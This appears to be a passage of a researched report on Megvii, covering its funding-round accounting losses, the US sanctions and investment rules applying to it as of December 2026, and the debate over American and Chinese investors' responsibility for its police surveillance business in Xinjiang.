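Such losses can grow quickly between funding rounds. Megvii raised $300 million by selling about 24 million C-2 shares at $12.29 each, and in early 2019 it sold D-1 shares at $28.48. Valuing the C-2 shares at the new price would have increased the debt by about $395 million, and Megvii would have recorded a loss of that size without spending anything. The real calculation was more complicated because each series had different rights.

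A stock market listing normally solves this problem because the preferred shares become ordinary shares, the holders give up their right to a refund, and the revaluations stop. Investors reading Megvii's prospectus could therefore ignore most of the losses when judging whether the business might survive.

Not all of Megvii's losses could be ignored. In 2018 the company lost about RMB530 million from other causes, equal to more than 60% of the revenue in its Shanghai accounts. It was spending far more than it earned and needed either new investors or much higher sales.

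### The position in December 2026

Four separate American measures have applied to Megvii or could affect companies it owns:

| Measure | Date | What it restricts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | October 2019 | Supplying Megvii with items covered by US export rules | Probably still applies |
| Treasury investment ban | December 2021 | American trading in Megvii's listed securities | Probably still applies, with little effect while Megvii is unlisted |
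| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | January 2024 | Mainly US Defense Department purchasing | Megvii removed in January 2025 |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | Supplying companies at least half owned by those on the Entity List | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The first two entries are marked "probably" because neither listing has a set expiry date and no removal of Megvii from either is known. Biometric Update reported Megvii's removal from the Pentagon's list, but that does not imply that other US restrictions were lifted. The Defense Department compiles that list under a different law, which covers companies that have certain ties to the Chinese military or state and operate, directly or indirectly, in the United States. A company that sells surveillance systems to the police may not meet those criteria.

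Megvii was also absent from the next version, published in June 2026, although that version included other Chinese surveillance companies. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) names SenseTime, Yitu, CloudWalk, Hikvision and Dahua, as well as Alibaba.

The affiliates rule would close a gap that lets companies on the Entity List buy American goods through unlisted subsidiaries. It would automatically apply the list's restrictions to any business in which listed companies own at least 50%, whether directly, indirectly or jointly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The same document suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

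If the rule returns, it will extend Megvii's restrictions to its majority-owned subsidiaries but not to shareholders such as Sinovation and Alibaba, because restrictions pass from an owner down to the companies it owns. The rule may not cover Megvii's Beijing business, because the Cayman parent controlled it through contracts and the rule's test is based on ownership. But the Beijing addresses in the original Entity List entry suggest that officials meant to include that business from the start.

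The rule also wouldn't apply to a company merely because one of Megvii's founders runs it. Yin's appointment at Lifan was part of a wider move into cars. Sources told Sun that Megvii planned to enter the smart vehicle business, using its experience with sensors and robotics. Tang Wenbin, another founder, now runs Dexmal, a robotics start-up in Beijing.

Little is public about how much business Megvii still does. In July 2026, a contributor to the Chinese site TMTPost wrote, under a headline announcing the end of Megvii, that its old Beijing headquarters was almost deserted, while Dexmal, less than a kilometre away, was fitting out new offices and preparing to double its staff. The headline is probably an exaggeration, since an empty former headquarters doesn't prove that a company has closed. The contributor also suggested that Megvii's investors, who never got a stock market listing, may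 instead have bought a "priority right" to invest in a founder's next company. This is a figure of speech, since shares in Megvii don't in themselves give Sinovation or anyone else a claim on Lifan or Dexmal.

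## The criticism of investors in Chinese facial recognition

Oregon's state treasury, which oversees public employees' retirement funds and other state investments, had an indirect stake in Megvii in 2019. It was a limited partner of GGV Capital, a Californian venture firm that invested heavily in China. From February 2019, during Megvii's $750 million Series D, GGV bought shares in the company with pooled money that included Oregon's.

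GGV invested between $15 million and $20 million in Megvii, according to *The CCP's Investors* (2024), the House Select Committee on the CCP's report on five American venture firms. That would buy at most about 0.5% of a company valued at about $4 billion. Oregon's share of the fund isn't public. If it were 5%, a hypothetical figure, Oregon's part of the Megvii investment would have been between $750,000 and $1 million.

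### The BuzzFeed News investigation

In the BuzzFeed News article *US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China's Surveillance State*, Mac (2019) traced American money in Megvii and its rival SenseTime. He used PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, and public financial disclosures to find institutions that had committed money to the investment firms known to have backed the two companies. He found six prominent universities and at least 19 public pension plans or retirement systems with an indirect interest in at least one of the companies. The true number is probably higher, because many limited partners don't have to disclose their investments.

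The pension plans' money went mostly to SenseTime. Fourteen plans had stakes in it through the private equity firm Silver Lake, and Oregon's treasury is the only state investor that Mac specifically connected to Megvii. Most of the universities were linked to Megvii. Princeton, Duke and MIT had committed money to Qiming, which first invested in Megvii in 2014 alongside Sinovation, and the University of Texas System and Northwestern had backed GGV. Only the University of Michigan was linked to SenseTime.

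Some of these links are better supported than others. A venture firm runs several funds, and a limited partner has an interest in a company only if the fund it invested in bought the shares. Mac identified the pool of money that GGV used, but for Princeton, Duke and MIT he named only the firm. His article of 30 May 2019 also repeated Human Rights Watch's original claim that the Xinjiang police app used Face++, a few days before the organisation corrected its report.

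Most of the institutions didn't answer or declined to comment. Princeton said that as a limited partner it had no control over a manager's specific decisions. Only the Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association said it would evaluate its investment, which was in SenseTime.

Princeton's answer is accurate once an institution has committed its money. But Ilya Strebulaev, a finance professor at Stanford, told Mac that limited partners can rule out whole sectors when they negotiate the agreement. A Silicon Valley investor said these agreements sometimes exclude firearms or gambling, but the investor had never seen a clause on human rights. Institutions could therefore have avoided investing in police surveillance, but they had to exclude it before they knew which companies the fund would choose.

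BuzzFeed News' *US Lawmakers Want An Examination Of The US Money Funding Surveillance Tech* followed in June 2019 with reactions from Congress. Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Tom Suozzi called for more scrutiny of American institutions' ties to Megvii and SenseTime. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon said American-run funds should examine their investments and "seriously consider divesting" from companies whose technology was used in the abuses. Merkley and Rubio were among 17 senators backing a bill on human rights in Xinjiang, and five of the 17 came from states whose public pension plans had an indirect interest in either company. Rubio didn't directly address Florida's interest.

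The pressure on pension funds seems to have had little effect. CalPERS, California's public employees' fund and the largest in the country, declined to comment in 2019 and committed $282 million to Sequoia's Chinese funds in 2022, according to CIO's *US Venture Capital Firms' China Investments Scrutinized by Congress*. In 2024 it told CIO it was following the discussions in Washington and would comply with any new government requirements.

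### GGV and the House committee

In a July 2023 letter to GGV, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) cited 43 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021 and wrote that Megvii "actively supports the surveillance of Uyghurs". In September, GGV announced that it would split into two independent partnerships, one American and one Asian, as Jiang reported for the South China Morning Post. The Asian business is now called Granite Asia, according to the newspaper's *Tech venture capital firm GGV's Asia business weighs a foray into private debt*.

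The committee reported in February 2024 that GGV, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia and Walden International had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies that it linked to human rights abuses, the military or China's semiconductor ambitions. GGV's investment in Megvii was less than 1% of that total.

GGV thought Megvii's police customers made it a more attractive investment. Its internal memo from November 2018, written before it invested, repeatedly and favourably noted that government bodies including the Ministry of Public Security used Megvii's technology. The memo described rapid growth in AI for public security, but did not list the potential abuse of Megvii's products as a risk.

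GGV told the committee that it wasn't aware of any abuse at the time and that American investment banks were already working on Megvii's listing. It also pointed to Megvii's prospectus, in which the company described its technology as intended for "civil purposes". But Megvii filed that prospectus in August 2019, six months after GGV began investing, so GGV can't have relied on the published version, though it may have seen a draft.

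Public reports also gave GGV good reason to ask questions, even without proof of abuse. In 2017 Chinese media described Megvii as an official technical support unit of a police video laboratory in Xinjiang, and a September 2018 article reported that Megvii had shown a new city surveillance system at a police equipment fair there. Megvii told Mac that it had never had a contract with the laboratory, and showing a product at a fair doesn't mean that anyone bought it.

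The committee went further and treated Megvii's involvement in tracking Uyghurs as fact. Its examples, including the Huawei test, show marketing and capability but not a system in use.

GGV has since tried to sell its Megvii shares, but the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that it had struggled, partly because few buyers wanted them. Qiming's founding managing partner, Gary Rieschel, told Mac in 2019 that the firm had sold nearly all of its position over the previous year, when the price of new Megvii shares was rising from $12.29 to $28.48. An early investor could evidently find buyers then, so that was probably Sinovation's best chance to sell, if it ever wanted to.

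### The dispute over BHR Partners

The most political criticism concerned BHR Partners, a Chinese investment firm also known as Bohai Harvest RST, whose board included Joe Biden's son Hunter. The Intercept (2019) reported in May 2019 that BHR had bought a stake in Megvii two years earlier. The connection drew more attention that October, when the US added Megvii to the Entity List while Joe Biden was seeking the Democratic nomination for president.

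Fox Business had to correct a claim in *Hunter Biden's BHR owns stake in Chinese company blacklisted by US* that Hunter Biden personally owned part of Megvii. He owned 10% of BHR but wasn't a limited partner in the funds that held the Megvii shares. His lawyer told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Biden had acquired the 10% in October 2017.

Funds managed by BHR held nearly 2% of Megvii, according to the company's Hong Kong prospectus, as reported in *Hunter Biden Holds Stake in Chinese Company Sanctioned for Human-Rights Abuses*, a 2020 article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. Most of any gain on the shares would go to the people who had put money into the funds. Hunter Biden's 10% stake in BHR therefore did not mean that he owned 0.2% of Megvii, though he could still have gained if the investment did well.

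Megvii told the Free Beacon that a small group of Chinese investors had supplied all the money in the two BHR vehicles, and that none of it was American. Megvii was relying on documents from BHR, so its statement isn't independent confirmation. Donald Trump and his allies used BHR against Joe Biden in the 2020 campaign. PolitiFact found no evidence that Joe Biden or his son Hunter had broken the law, although ethics experts told it that Joe Biden would have been better served if Hunter had stayed out of the firm.

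### American limits on investing in China

None of these investors had to sell their shares when Megvii went on the Entity List. When the House committee published its report, American law still didn't generally stop venture firms from backing Chinese start-ups. The committee recommended banning investment in companies already on American government lists. It also recommended limits on investment in whole technologies, because a start-up with no connection to the police or the military when it first raises money may develop one later.

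A ban based on lists would not have affected Sinovation's investments in 2013 and 2014, because Megvii didn't appear on any such list until 2019. A ban on investing in Chinese facial recognition could have applied in those years, but only to investors under American jurisdiction.

President Biden had already signed an executive order in August 2023 to restrict investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. AVCJ reported that the order made "US persons" responsible for complying, which raised questions about American firms with Chinese affiliates. The Treasury's rule under the order took effect on 2 January 2025. It forbids US persons to invest in a Chinese company that develops AI intended for government intelligence or mass surveillance. It also sets limits based on the computing power used to train a system, but facial recognition software from 2013 would have been far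 below them.

This rule would probably have stopped GGV's 2019 investment, because GGV was an American firm and its own memo shows that it knew the police used Megvii's products. Sinovation's investment would probably have been allowed. Sinovation is a Chinese firm, so the rule would have applied only if Americans controlled the firm, directed the decision or supplied the money. Even if it had applied, Megvii had no police product in 2013 and isn't known to have been planning one for mass surveillance.

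The rule gives limited partners a reason to negotiate. An American institution that puts more than $2 million into a foreign fund can protect itself by getting a binding promise that the fund won't use the institution's money for prohibited deals. This promise resembles the kind of clause that Mac's Silicon Valley source had never seen, although it protects American security policy rather than human rights in general.

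Congress put the restrictions into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The Act gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

### Sinovation's responsibility

Neither BuzzFeed News article mentions Sinovation, nor does the main text of the House committee's report. This doesn't clear the firm, because Mac and the committee were investigating American investment, and the committee examined only US-based firms. The documented controversy over Sinovation itself is the face data dispute of September 2020, which concerned app users' privacy, not Xinjiang. It isn't established who the limited partners in Sinovation's early funds were, whether any were American, or whether the firm had a human rights policy when it invested.

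In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee argued that people in China were more willing to trade some privacy for convenience, and that this helped Chinese companies gather data. His argument is about consumers who choose to use an app, and it doesn't carry over to people whom police cameras scan in the street. In September 2020, Lee and his colleague Anita Huang made statements about where Megvii's clients kept their data. As the press reported them, the statements did not discuss police use.

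Sinovation's best defence is that it invested in 2013 and 2014, before Megvii sold its first security camera in 2015 and before the mass detentions in Xinjiang began in late 2016. It was easy to guess in 2013 that police would want facial recognition, but much harder to foresee a campaign on that scale or Megvii's connection to it. GGV invested later, when Megvii's police business was well known and journalists had already reported on the camps.

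But the timing is a defence only of the decision to invest. Caixin still described Sinovation as an investor in September 2020, almost a year after the US government put Megvii on the Entity List. If Sinovation still held shares then, it had to decide whether to keep them, with far more information than it had in 2013.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the usual standard for that decision. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, before Sinovation invested. They aren't legally binding. Under them, companies should look for human rights risks in their own work and business relationships, and keep checking as circumstances change. The UN human rights office has said that a minority shareholding can count as such a relationship. A company that finds a problem should use its influence to reduce the harm, try to gain more influence if it has too little, and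 consider ending the relationship if that fails. The US State Department told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that it was urging companies doing business in China to follow these principles.

Sinovation couldn't have forced Megvii to stop selling to the police, because its stake was probably below 5% and the founders' shares carried extra votes. A small shareholder can still ask questions, though, and by 2021 Megvii's terms gave preferred shareholders the right to do so.

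In June 2019 Megvii told BuzzFeed News that it required clients not to "weaponize" its technology or use it to infringe human rights. It didn't explain how it enforced this requirement and declined to provide any document describing it. An investor was in a better position than a journalist to find out whether Megvii had ever inspected a police system or turned down a customer. It is not known whether Sinovation asked, and it may have done so privately.

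Investors can also argue that Megvii would have found the money elsewhere. This is almost certainly true of GGV's investment, since its $15 million to $20 million was less than 3% of a round that also included money from Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund and Chinese state banks. A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarised by Winston & Strawn (2023), found that most investment in Chinese AI companies came from Chinese investors. According to the study, American screening of such investments would probably not cripple China's long-term progress in AI.

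Those findings don't establish whether another investor would have replaced Sinovation in 2013, when Megvii had almost no revenue. The state and Gulf investors came years later. But the company needed only $2.0 million, and Qiming invested the following year at nearly seven times the price per share. If Sinovation had declined, another venture firm would quite likely have led the first round, perhaps a little later or on worse terms for the founders. Qiming's investment isn't conclusive evidence of this, because by then Megvii had had a year to use Sinovation's money and contacts.

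Sinovation's contacts may have been harder to replace than its money. The House Select Committee on the CCP argued that American venture firms gave Chinese start-ups credibility, advice and introductions that mattered as much as funding. The committee was writing about American firms, but Sinovation has confirmed that it introduced Megvii to business partners. The known examples are consumer companies such as Meitu, and there is no evidence that Sinovation helped Megvii sell to the police. Its help makes it partly responsible for Megvii's early survival, which is a much weaker charge than helping to build a surveillance system.

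Whether an investor is replaceable also has little bearing on whether profiting from a company is right. Ryan Barry of the World Uyghur Congress told the Washington Free Beacon in 2020 that American investors "absolutely" had an ethical duty to divest from companies linked to the persecution of Uyghurs, because they would otherwise profit from people's suffering. If Barry is right, the same reasoning would apply to a Chinese investor. However, selling existing shares to another investor takes no money away from Megvii. It ends the seller's involvement and may embarrass the company, but the buyer may care less about how the police use Megvii's cameras.
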